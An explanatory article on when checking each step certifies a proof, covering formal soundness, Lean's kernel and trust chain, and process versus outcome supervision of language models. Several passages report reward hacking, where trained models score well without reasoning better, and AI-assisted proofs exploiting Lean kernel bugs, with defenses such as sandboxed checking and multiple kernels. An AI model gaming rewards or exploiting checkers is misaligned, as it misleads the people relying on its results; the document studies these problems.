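# When step-by-step checking certifies a whole proof: formal and informal reasoning

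## What does it mean to check a proof one step at a time?

A proof is a step-by-step argument for why a mathematical statement must be true. People usually check one by reading it in order and asking whether each step follows from what came before. How much they learn from this depends on the form of the proof, even for elementary theorems such as that the sum of two even numbers is even.

A textbook would prove it roughly like this:

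> Let m and n be even. Then m = 2a and n = 2b for some integers a and b, so m + n = 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which is even.

We can also write the same argument as a numbered list, giving the rule used on each line. Here m and n are integers, and "even" means "equal to 2 times some integer".

1. m is even. *(Assumption)*
2. n is even. *(Assumption)*
3. m = 2a, where a is an integer. *(Definition of "even", line 1; a is a new name)*
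4. n = 2b, where b is an integer. *(Definition of "even", line 2; b is a new name)*
5. m + n = 2a + 2b. *(Replacing equals by equals, lines 3 and 4)*
6. 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). *(Distributive law)*
7. m + n = 2(a + b). *(Chaining equalities, lines 5 and 6)*
8. a + b is an integer. *(The sum of two integers is an integer, lines 3 and 4)*
9. m + n is even. *(Definition of "even", lines 7 and 8)*
10. If m and n are even, then m + n is even. *(Closing the assumptions in lines 1 and 2)*
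11. For all integers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. *(Generalization: nothing else was assumed about m and n)*

Checking the list takes no understanding of numbers. A clerk with a sheet of rules could do it by comparing patterns. For example, line 6 has the shape of the distributive law, and line 9 has the shape of the definition. At the end the clerk knows that line 11 follows, by the listed rules, from the definition of "even" and a couple of basic facts about integers. The clerk has not checked whether those facts are true or whether the rules are sound.

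The textbook proof omits line 8, the reason for using two letters a and b instead of one, and the reason an argument about m and n covers every pair of even numbers. A trained reader fills all this in without noticing. The check shows that the reader found no gap they could not fill. For a proof this short, that is as good as certainty, but it depends on the reader in a way the clerk's result does not.

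### Valid steps and the two meanings of "sound"

Logicians call the list a formal proof, which is a finite list or tree of statements in an exact language. Each statement is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. (Making an assumption counts as one of the rules, and a fully formal version would use symbols instead of English.) The textbook paragraph is an informal proof. Mathematicians write informal proofs for human readers in natural language and ordinary notation, and they leave out routine detail.

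A step is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The premises themselves don't have to be true. The step "All odd numbers are prime; 9 is odd; therefore 9 is prime" is valid, but it can reach a false conclusion because its first premise is false.

The word "sound" has two uses here. An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, so the argument about 9 is valid but unsound. A formal system, meaning a language together with its axioms and rules, is sound if everything provable in it from true premises is true. This second kind of soundness is a property of the whole system, so it covers every possible proof in it. One can write the argument about 9 in a sound system, because the fault lies in a premise rather than in the rules. Adding the rule "from 'if P then Q' and Q, conclude P" would make the system unsound, even though some arguments that use the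 rule would happen to have true conclusions.

### Lean and Mathlib

Formal proofs of serious theorems are much too long for a clerk to check. Mathematicians use a proof assistant, software that checks each inference as people (and lately AI systems) write a formal proof. Lean is the one they use most. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft and persuaded the company to make it open-source. Mario Carneiro, then a graduate student, and Johannes Hölzl started its mathematical library, Mathlib, in 2017. Mathlib is a shared collection of formal definitions and theorems that people review before adding. It now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. An author who needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite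 it from the library instead of proving it again.

The obstacle to writing formal proofs used to be labor. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines of Lean that its AI had produced in 11 days. Hales calls this process autoformalization, in which an AI system reads a paper written for people and produces a formal proof.

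### Supervising steps and supervising answers

Language models also reason in steps, mostly in ordinary prose, and their trainers must decide what to reward. Outcome supervision trains or judges a model by its final answer alone, while process supervision does so by the quality of its reasoning steps. Both usually use a second model, called a reward model, whose scores stand in for a human grader's. An outcome reward model estimates whether the final answer is right, while a process reward model scores each step.

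A solution can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, even on a very simple problem. One grade-school problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model that had learned from final answers alone correctly worked out that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote, nonsensically, that there are "2 days in a day", multiplied 6 by 2, and answered 12. Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks because the final answer is right.

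The example comes from *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022), the first thorough experimental comparison of the two methods. The argument for supervising steps is a little older. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces one line of it mainly to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, by way of the writer Holden Karnofsky. The research organization Ought (2022) made the case at length a few months before the experiments. It pointed out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. Ought wanted the same kind of trust in AI systems because some tasks, such as forecasting decades ahead, don't produce outcomes in time to learn from, and because a system that learns from outcomes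 has an incentive to game whatever measures them.

Uesato and colleagues, at DeepMind, tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Training on final answers alone gave 23.5% wrong answers, and training on human-written solutions gave 22.3%. Among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% from the first model contained at least one wrong step, compared with 11.4% from the second. These step-error rates are uncertain, however. The first falls to 7.9% if both human raters must agree that a step is wrong, and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. The corresponding range for the second model, 4.8% to 18.0%, overlaps with it. So even with grade-school arithmetic, competent people disagree quite often about whether a step in English is correct.

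About six months later, a team at OpenAI scaled the idea up in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023). They paid people to label each step of 75,000 model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral, which produced about 800,000 labels. The problems came from MATH, a much harder set at competition level. The team trained a process reward model on the step labels and an outcome reward model on final answers, then had each pick the best of many solutions to each problem. The process model's picks were right on 78.2% of the MATH test problems, ahead of the outcome model's. On recent science and mathematics exams, the process model's picks were right 72.9% of the time and the outcome model's 63.8%. The training data for the two large models were not comparable, so the team also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the type of supervision, and process supervision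 again did better.

Two details limit what this result shows about reasoning. First, the test counted correct final answers, so it shows that scoring steps is a good way to find correct answers, but not how many of the chosen solutions were correct at every step. Second, the model that wrote the solutions never learned from the step scores; the reward model only chose among its solutions. OpenAI's public announcement, *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), went further and described an alignment benefit, saying that the method trains a model to produce reasoning "that is endorsed by humans". Human endorsement fairly describes what the labels record, but it is a weaker property than validity.

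### What became of the method

Process supervision did not become the standard way to train reasoning models. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while building R1, its first widely used reasoning model, and dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives three reasons. It is hard to define what counts as one step in general reasoning. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels do not scale. Finally, when the judge is a model, training leads to reward hacking, in which the model being trained finds ways to score well without reasoning better. DeepSeek instead rewarded final answers, which simple rules could check, and got very strong results. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (July 2026) states that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on outcome rewards alone.

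Developers became interested in the reasoning itself again when they turned from problems with numerical answers to proofs, which have no final number to compare. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, also at DeepSeek, note that a model can reach a correct answer "through flawed logic or fortunate errors". They trained a verifier to read a whole natural-language proof, list its faults and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier could earn full reward by guessing the right grade while inventing the faults, so they trained another model to check whether the faults were real. In the most compute-intensive setting, the system kept revising a proof until it passed 64 separate readings by the verifier or ran out of rounds. Human experts then gave its solutions to the 2024 Putnam competition, an undergraduate contest, 118 points out of 120. The best human score was 90. This is impressive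 evidence that a model can learn to judge informal proofs well. Still, the 64 readings are not independent because they all come from one verifier, and a fault that it systematically overlooks could survive all of them.

Meanwhile, researchers looked for cheaper ways to label steps. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe dozens in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*. A common one has a model continue from a given step many times and counts how often it reaches the right answer. This count measures the step's value, which *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) distinguishes from its correctness. A false step can have a high value if models usually recover from it. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses no step labels. It trains a small model to judge steps using only whether whole solutions were right. The model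 scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. It beat much larger general-purpose models, but in a good number of solutions it still missed the error or reported one that wasn't there. The newest source of labels is the formal proof checker Lean, used in *LeanPRM* (2026).

A language model used as a judge can also reward the wrong thing. When *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) used one to score steps during training, the resulting model often wrote in a rambling, self-questioning style, perhaps because the judge treated that style as a sign of care. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes process reward models, which predict whether a step is good, from programs, which can sometimes check it. Nearly all process supervision so far has relied on prediction rather than the kind of checking the clerk did with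 the sheet of rules.

### The hope and the objection

All this work rests on the hope that if every step is good, the whole is good. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) adopts as a modeling principle that "a reasoning chain is as strong as its weakest link". Lightman and colleagues built the same idea into their method twice. They scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that its individual steps were correct, so 20 steps at 99% each give about 82% for the whole. They also sent their labelers solutions that the process reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, reasoning that the model must have misjudged at least one step in each. The inference from a wrong answer to a bad step holds if a "correct" step is a valid one. It is less secure if a "correct" step is one that a labeler found acceptable. Labelers could mark a "subtly misleading" step as neutral, and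 the best-performing way of scoring solutions counted neutral steps as good.

The objection is that every step of a proof can pass inspection and the conclusion can still be false. For example, suppose the textbook proof used the same letter for two different integers. Let m and n be even. An even number is twice some integer, so m = 2a, and likewise n = 2a. Then m + n = 4a, so the sum of two even numbers is always a multiple of 4. But 2 + 4 = 6, which is not a multiple of 4, even though each sentence resembles one that the reader has accepted many times. The clerk would catch the mistake at line 4 of the numbered list, without knowing what an even number is, because the rule there requires a new name and a is already in use.

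If the numbered list is written in a sound system, one can prove that correct lines never lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so checking each line certifies the whole proof. For the paragraph, checking each step is a rule of thumb that works very well on short proofs by careful authors. Most of what language models write resembles the paragraph. Under what conditions does step-by-step checking provably certify a whole proof, and can a machine make ordinary reasoning meet those conditions by translating it into a language like Lean's?

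## Why do valid steps guarantee the conclusion in a formal system?

The clerk's list certifies its last line because of the soundness theorem, which is about the rules rather than any particular proof. The theorem's proof shows that no rule can lead from truth to falsehood, however the symbols are interpreted, and then applies this to each line of the list in turn.

An interpretation, or model, fixes which objects the variables range over and what each symbol means. For example, "x + y = y + x" is true for all x and y if the objects are integers and + is addition, but it can be false if the objects are strings of letters and + joins them end to end, because "ab" and "ba" differ. Within a model, an assignment gives each variable a value, so that a statement such as "m is even" becomes true or false. The soundness theorem concerns only models in which the axioms are true.

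### The soundness argument

Most lines of a proof depend on assumptions. Written in full, a line has the form Γ ⊢ A, where A is the statement and Γ, the context, lists every assumption still open. Line 9 of the list in the previous section is, in full:

> m is even, n is even ⊢ m + n is even

Call a line correct if, in every model of the axioms, every assignment that makes all of Γ true also makes A true. The aim is to show that every line of a formal proof is correct. Here are two of the rules, with → for "if … then" and ∀ for "for all":

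Modus ponens lets us conclude Γ ⊢ B from Γ ⊢ A → B and Γ ⊢ A. Generalization lets us conclude Γ ⊢ ∀x A(x) from Γ ⊢ A(x), provided that x is not free in any assumption in Γ.

A variable is free in a statement if no "for all" or "there is" inside the statement governs it. So x is free in "x is even" but not in "for all x, 2x is even".

Take modus ponens first. Suppose its premises, A → B and A, are correct. Then both are true under every assignment that makes Γ true. An "if … then" statement with a true first part and a false second part is false, so B must also be true under each of these assignments. The conclusion B is therefore correct.

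For generalization, suppose Γ ⊢ A(x) is correct, and again choose an assignment that makes Γ true. Pick any object d in the model and change the value of x to d, leaving the other variables alone. Since x is not free in any assumption in Γ, Γ is still true. The premise is correct, so A(x) is true under the new assignment, which means A is true of d. Since d could have been any object, ∀x A(x) is true under the original assignment.

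Logicians check the remaining rules in the same way, then argue by induction on the length of the proof. A line that uses no earlier line is either an axiom, which is true in every model we are considering, or an assumption, which has the form A ⊢ A and is trivially correct. Every other line follows from earlier lines by a rule, and if those lines are correct, so is the new one. There can therefore be no first incorrect line, so every line is correct. If the last line has no open assumptions, its statement is true in every model of the axioms, however long the proof is.

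### Why a local check is enough

The side condition on generalization may look like a technicality. To see what it does, suppose someone generalizes straight after line 9, before closing the assumptions:

> m is even, n is even ⊢ for all integers m and n, m + n is even

This line is incorrect. When m and n are both 2, the assumptions are true but the statement after ⊢ is false, because 1 + 2 = 3. The clerk rejects the step because m and n are free in the open assumptions. In the original list, line 10 moves the assumptions into the statement ("if m and n are even, then …") before line 11 generalizes.

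The clerk could reject the bad step without remembering how the proof had gone so far or what its author was trying to do, because the line itself contained everything the step depended on. The same is true of the faulty proof that used one letter for two integers. When its author writes n = 2a, the context already contains m = 2a, so the name a is taken.

Checking steps one at a time can certify a whole formal proof because each line records its full context, so nothing elsewhere in the proof can make a locally correct step wrong. If a step relied on an unrecorded convention from three pages earlier, a checker could approve it and still be wrong about what it established.

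### What the argument needs

The soundness argument uses several conditions, and it is easiest to see what each one does by removing it.

The guarantee needs an exact language, in which a symbol means the same thing on every line. "Zero is a natural number" is true in textbooks that start the natural numbers at 0, and "every natural number is positive" is true in textbooks that start them at 1. Together they imply, by a valid step, that zero is positive. The argument fails because no single model makes both premises true.

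The rules must also handle variable names exactly. For every integer x, there is an integer y different from x. We may put any integer in place of x, but if we put y there, we get "there is an integer y different from y", which is false. Peano Lab's *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, which documents a small teaching proof assistant, explains the usual remedy. The software replaces each variable's name with a number showing how many quantifiers back its own quantifier is. It must still adjust these numbers correctly whenever it substitutes one expression for another, so a checker has to get substitution right too.

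For proofs to be checkable, a program must also be able to decide whether each step follows the rules. A system whose only rule is "write down any true statement about the whole numbers" is sound, but nobody could check its proofs, because no program can tell in general which of those statements are true.

Lean comes close to this limit. Its kernel, the small program that checks each inference, often has to unfold definitions and compute to decide whether two expressions are equal, and no program can decide this in every case for Lean's theory. The kernel's procedure sometimes stops without an answer. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* describes a second version of the kernel, written in Lean, that stops after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions, a depth that is enough to check all of Mathlib. Stopping without an answer doesn't affect soundness, because a proof counts only if the kernel accepts it.

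Assumptions must be explicit. From x² = y² we can conclude x = y if both numbers are positive. An author who is thinking only of lengths may use this rule without stating the condition, and someone who then applies it to (−1)² = 1² will conclude that −1 = 1.

Every step must pass the check, because if a single bad line yields 0 = 1, valid rules can then derive any statement. Checking a sample of the lines is therefore a poor substitute for checking them all. If one line in a 13-million-line proof is bad, a reader who checks a random 1% of the lines has a 99% chance of missing it.

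Spot checks can work if the proof is first re-encoded. The PCP theorem (for "probabilistically checkable proof"), which Sanjeev Arora, Shmuel Safra and others proved in 1992, shows how to encode a formal proof so that a checker needs to read only a few randomly chosen bits. One method turns the proof into a list of numbers and treats them as values of a polynomial. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so if we write out the values at many more points, even a small difference between two proofs shows up almost everywhere. The rules of the system become equations between these values, arranged so that breaking a single rule makes a large share of the tests fail. The encoding of a correct proof passes every test. If the statement has no proof of the given length, any text fails a random test with probability at least one half, so 100 independent tests bring the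 chance of a wrong acceptance below one in 10³⁰. The number of bits in each test does not grow with the length of the proof. But someone must first write a complete formal proof, and the encoded version is longer. The theorem therefore reduces only the amount of reading, and it does not justify checking just a sample of the lines in an ordinary proof.

The last condition is that the property each step preserves must survive a long chain of steps, as truth does but high probability does not. In a raffle with 1,000 tickets and one winner, "ticket 1 will lose" is 99.9% likely, and the same is true of every other ticket. The rule "from A and B, conclude 'A and B'" is valid, and each use of it lowers the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point. After 999 uses, we reach "every ticket will lose", which is certainly false.

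### The even-numbers theorem in Lean

Lean's language is a type theory, in which every expression has a type. For example, the number 3 can have the type Int, the type of integers. Statements are also types, and the proofs of a statement are the expressions of that type. A proof of A → B is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. A proof of ∀x A(x) is a function that takes any object x and returns a proof of A(x). Checking a proof is therefore the same as checking the types in a computer program.

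The typing rules that Carneiro sets out include counterparts to both rules above. Modus ponens corresponds to applying a function to an argument. If f has type A → B and p has type A, then f p has type B. Generalization corresponds to constructing a function. If an expression e has type B in the context Γ, x : α (meaning Γ followed by a variable x of type α), then the function taking x to e has type ∀x : α, B in the context Γ. The order of the context enforces the side condition. Each type in the context may contain only variables declared before it, and x comes last, so no type in Γ can contain x.

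Here is the even-numbers theorem in Lean:

```lean
def IsEven (k : Int) : Prop := ∃ c : Int, k = 2 * c

theorem even_add_even (m n : Int) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by rw [ha, hb, Int.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines "even", with ∃ for "there is" and Prop for the type of statements. The next two state the theorem and name its two assumptions hm and hn. The lines after "by" are a tactic script, a series of commands for building the proof. The two "obtain" commands introduce a and b, and name the facts that m = 2a and n = 2b as ha and hb. The last line gives a + b as the number whose double is m + n. The "rw" command proves this by replacing m and n with 2a and 2b and applying the distributive law, called Int.mul_add in the library.

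The script is a set of instructions, not the proof itself. Running it produces a proof term, the complete record that the kernel checks. The term that Lean builds is wordier than this one, which does the same job:

```lean
fun m n hm hn =>
  Exists.elim hm (fun a ha =>
    Exists.elim hn (fun b hb =>
      Exists.intro (a + b)
        (Eq.trans (congr (congrArg HAdd.hAdd ha) hb)
                  (Eq.symm (Int.mul_add 2 a b)))))
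```

The kernel works out the type of this term piece by piece. It first adds m, n, hm and hn to the context, then a, ha, b and hb. The part with "congr" replaces equals by equals and has type m + n = 2a + 2b (line 5 of the clerk's list). Int.mul_add has type 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b, and Eq.symm reverses it (line 6). Eq.trans chains the two equations into m + n = 2(a + b) (line 7). The kernel also confirms that a + b is an integer (line 8). Exists.intro combines a number with a proof that it works, and the result has type "there is an integer c such that m + n = 2c" (line 9).

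As the kernel leaves each function, it moves that function's variables from the context into the type, which corresponds to lines 10 and 11. Once it has a type for the whole term, it compares that type with the one the author wrote as the theorem's statement. The two match once the kernel unfolds the definition of IsEven, so it accepts the proof.

Replacing a + b with the wrong witness, a, in the last line of the script changes the claim to m + n = 2a. The script then fails before the kernel checks anything. After the first two replacements, the remaining goal is 2a + 2b = 2a, and "rw" reports an error because there is nowhere to apply the distributive law.

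Suppose, though, that a faulty tactic missed the problem and built the same term as before, with "Exists.intro a" in it. With a as the number, Exists.intro needs a proof of m + n = 2a, but the next argument has the type m + n = 2(a + b). The kernel cannot make 2(a + b) and 2a match by unfolding and computing, so it rejects the term at this point.

The kernel would also reject b + a as the witness in this term, even though b + a is correct. It can't establish a + b = b + a for two unknown integers by computing, so the term would need one more step that uses this equality as a theorem. A rejection shows only that a term does not prove the statement, which may still be true.

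The kernel checks the finished term, so it doesn't matter how anyone found it. *What is the kernel?*, a guide to writing your own Lean checker, quotes the computer scientist Adam Chlipala on this principle, called the de Bruijn criterion, which says that "we can ignore the possibility of bugs during search" when deciding whether to believe a proof. The tests for Peano Lab include forgeries. In one, the developers construct a proof state for 0 = 1 that appears to have nothing left to prove, and confirm that the checker rejects it. Even an unreliable language model can therefore write tactic scripts, as long as the kernel has no bug that lets a bad term through.

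### What the guarantee is relative to

The soundness argument starts from models in which the axioms are true. For simple facts about even numbers, the integers are a sufficient model. A guarantee for everything provable in Lean needs a model of Lean's entire type theory, and the usual models are built in set theory.

Werner's *Sets in Types, Types in Sets* (1997) gives a simple set-theoretic interpretation of the type theory behind the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq), a close relative of Lean's. It interprets an ordinary type as a set and a function type as the set of all functions from one set to another. A false statement becomes the empty set, and a true statement becomes a set with exactly one element, so all proofs of it count as the same object. Werner then proves that if a term t has type T, the object that interprets t belongs to the set that interprets T. The proof is again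 by induction on the derivation, showing that each typing rule preserves this relationship. So nobody can prove a false statement from no assumptions, because the proof would have to be an element of the empty set.

Carneiro built a model of this kind for Lean's theory in his 2019 master's thesis. He notes that the soundness proof includes Lean's three standard axioms, among them the axiom of choice and an axiom stating that equivalent statements are equal. That last axiom holds in a model like Werner's because equivalent statements are either both the empty set or both the same one-element set.

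These models assume a little more than ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. Lean has an endless series of universes, which are types whose members are themselves types. The set that interprets a universe must be large enough to contain every function type built from its members. Werner and Carneiro both get such sets from inaccessible cardinals, infinite sizes too big to reach from below by taking power sets or by combining fewer, smaller sets. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that any exist. But a single proof uses only finitely many universes. In a 2024 exchange on Lean's discussion forum, Carneiro told Jason Rute, a researcher on AI for theorem proving, that a proof with n universes holds in ZFC with n inaccessible cardinals, "up to a bit of fencepost error". Many set theorists regard the existence of these cardinals as a mild assumption.

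Knowing that Lean is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, would not be enough, because a consistent system can still prove false statements about whole numbers. Bresolin and Mamino (2026) give an example in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*. If ZFC is consistent, then by a theorem of Gödel's it remains consistent when we add the axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". But the enlarged system proves that a contradiction can be derived from ZFC, which is false.

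Bresolin and Mamino rule this out for Lean, relative to set theory. They show that Lean and ZFC with inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, which covers whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Their example is the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. A mathematician who accepts this set theory and sees a Lean proof of the conjecture should believe the conjecture is true, not merely that it can be derived in Lean.

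If Lean is consistent, no one can remove the assumptions by proving inside Lean that Lean is sound. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency if a program can list its axioms and it can do a modest amount of arithmetic. Soundness implies consistency, so any soundness proof for Lean must assume something that Lean cannot prove. A proof inside Lean of its own consistency would be little evidence anyway, because an inconsistent system can prove every statement, including that it is consistent.

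There is little room to prove even a modest part of Lean sound from weaker assumptions. Carneiro (2026), in *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)*, considers Lean without the axiom of choice, with only two universes above Prop and with the principle that every statement is either true or false. Carneiro shows that this fragment proves the consistency of ZF, which is ZFC without choice, and has formalized the argument in about 2,000 lines of Lean. It had been natural to expect the fragment to be far weaker than ZF.

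If ZF were inconsistent, some finite derivation would show it. The fragment could prove that this derivation is valid, and would then prove both that ZF is consistent and that it isn't. So a proof that the fragment is consistent also proves that ZF is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, ZF cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, so nobody can construct a model of even this small part of Lean using ZF alone.

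The theorems about Lean's theory also rest mostly on informal proofs that people wrote and other people read, and these proofs have turned out to be harder than they looked. *An intuitionistic set theoretical model of fully dependent CCω* calls Werner's model "remarkably simple", but adds that Alexandre Miquel and Werner found in 2003 that proving it sound was less easy than it seemed. Carneiro reports an error in his own thesis, in the proof that any two types of the same term are equal, and has downgraded that theorem to a conjecture. His soundness result survives because another route to the model avoids that theorem, but proving the kernel correct still requires some version of the conjecture. According to *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026), work on proving such properties for the whole of Lean's theory was still ongoing in September 2026.

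Lean has also changed since 2019. The current version, Lean 4, has kernel features that the thesis did not cover, including a more general way of defining types by recursion. Carneiro says that the original soundness proof therefore no longer applies directly, although later work covers some of the changes. He believes the conjectures are true and is now formalizing the theory in Lean. One of his goals is to prove the theory consistent from an explicit assumption about large cardinals.

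## What must still be trusted when a machine accepts a proof?

The soundness theorem covers Lean's rules as they stand on paper. Anyone who believes a theorem because Lean accepted a proof of it is also trusting a program to have followed those rules. In full, acceptance rests on:

- the logic, meaning Lean's type theory and its standard axioms
- any other axioms that the author declared
- the kernel's code
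- the compiler that turned this code into a running program, and the hardware that ran it
- the match between the theorem that the kernel checked and the theorem that the author advertised

Trusting the logic, which the previous section covered, means trusting set theory with inaccessible cardinals. The other items on the list can fail even if the logic is flawless.

### Which axioms did the proof use?

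A Lean author can declare any statement as an axiom, including 0 = 1, and the kernel will accept proofs that use it. Authors also leave gaps while they work by writing "sorry" in place of a proof, and Lean fills each gap with an axiom that can prove anything. The editor puts two blue ticks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof, even if the proof cites a lemma that still contains a "sorry".

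To audit the axioms behind a Lean proof, a reader can run `#print axioms` followed by the theorem's name. The command lists every axiom used by the theorem or by anything it depends on. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, only three of these are harmless: `propext` (equivalent statements are equal), `Classical.choice` (the axiom of choice) and `Quot.sound` (which lets us build a new type by treating related objects as equal).

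Another kind of entry means that the proof relies on the compiler. Some tactics settle a long calculation by running compiled code, which is much faster than the kernel, and Lean records the answer as an axiom. In September 2026, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) described a case where the compiled version of a text-handling function disagreed with the function's logical definition on an extreme input. The mismatch allowed a contradiction to be derived, and from that a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, which received blue ticks. The kernel had no bug, and the audit revealed the reliance on compiled code as a fourth entry in the list of axioms. Lean's developers removed the mismatch within five days of the report.

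An audit is valid for only one version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives a one-line theorem that uses two axioms in Lean 4.35.0 and three in 4.36.0, with no change to the file. The newer version uses a different library proof of a routine fact, and that proof depends on the axiom of choice. The change is harmless, but it would embarrass an author who had advertised a proof that avoids choice.

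### Honest and hostile proofs

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The ticks and an axiom audit are enough for a colleague's honest attempt. The Lean Language Reference recommends stricter checks for proofs that may be malicious, and it includes all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that group.

The stricter checks are needed because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is building it. A hostile program could change the notation so that the theorem no longer means what it appears to mean. It could also add a theorem without sending it to the kernel, or attack the user's computer.

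A tool called comparator guards against this. The user writes a "challenge" file that states the theorem and leaves the proof blank. Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and exports the proof terms as plain data. Outside the sandbox, it confirms that the submission proves exactly the statement in the challenge, using the same definitions. It also checks the axioms and runs the exported proof through one or more kernels.

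The user still has to trust the logic, comparator itself and the sandbox, and must have written the right statement in the challenge. The user also has to assume that no single bug affects all the kernels. According to comparator's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, if nanoda, an independent kernel, checks the proof as well as Lean's kernel, the user need only assume that at least one of the two is correct.

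### Four questions to ask

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) appeared the next month to explain how much such code proves. Its practical test has four questions, which in slightly different words are:

1. Does the formal statement say the same thing as the theorem in the paper?
2. Does all the code compile?
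3. Does the code really prove that formal statement?
4. Does the proof depend on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Only a person who knows the subject can answer the first question, and the answer is sometimes no. For about 38 of OpenAI's 290 formalized results, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI did not claim that it did.

Answering the second question can take a lot of computing power when the proof is large. When Anthropic asked the post's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. Anthropic had to lend the author a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory before the author would comment on the proof. Comparator and an axiom audit can answer the third question, and checking the proof with other kernels is the main way to address the fourth.

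Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI, applied the four questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled in the newest version of Lean, and thirteen sentences on the site claimed more than the files proved. All of these faults were in things that a kernel does not check. The sample was small, the theorems were fairly easy, and the site was assessing its own work.

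### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The fourth question became practical in July 2026. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On July 25, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no "sorry", and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it.

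De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof was false. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a complicated kind of type definition, so a badly formed definition could lead it to accept a proof of anything. Nanoda did check that part, but Kumar had used a week-old version of nanoda with an unrelated bug, and the disproof exploited both bugs. Nanoda's bug had already been reported and fixed. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report.

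On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False" and reported the problem. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. According to that version's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the bug got past even comparator. Using comparator with an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught it.

De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's theory. By the soundness argument, checking every step is enough, but here the kernel had skipped a check. A third kernel, Carneiro's lean4lean, had the same bug because its treatment of these definitions was copied from the official one. Checking a proof with a second kernel therefore protects only against bugs that the two kernels don't share.

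Patrick Hulin had already found another kernel bug that month with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) announced the fix on July 22. Exploiting that bug required hostile code running in the same process as the kernel, so it did not affect comparator.

After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI helped Lean's developers search the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. The search found more mistakes, and de Moura lists six fixes. Going by the descriptions in the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), three of these closed soundness bugs, one closed a possible soundness bug, and two fixed lesser problems. Only one of the bugs could have got past comparator running Lean's kernel alone, and Nanoda caught all of them.

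These were all bugs that people had gone looking for. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, reports never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to. Breitner still takes the danger seriously, because AI models have become very good at finding such bugs and are writing more and more of the proofs.

### Is a second checker worth having?

Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson (2026), who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, drew a much less favorable lesson. *Why is it all in the kernel?* argues that Lean's design is wrong in two ways.

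Paulson's first complaint is about storing proof terms. Decades ago, Robin Milner designed the programming language ML so that a proof assistant could do without them. In his scheme, "theorem" is a protected type of data, and ML allows only the kernel's few functions, one for each rule of inference, to create a theorem. Once the kernel has created a theorem, the program can discard the proof.

Lean keeps the whole proof term, which takes a great deal of memory. The usual justification is that a second program can then check it. Paulson knew of no case in which a second checker had caught a soundness error that the first one missed, and he compares the practice to towing a spare car everywhere you go. When Lean's checker eventually failed, the second checker failed too.

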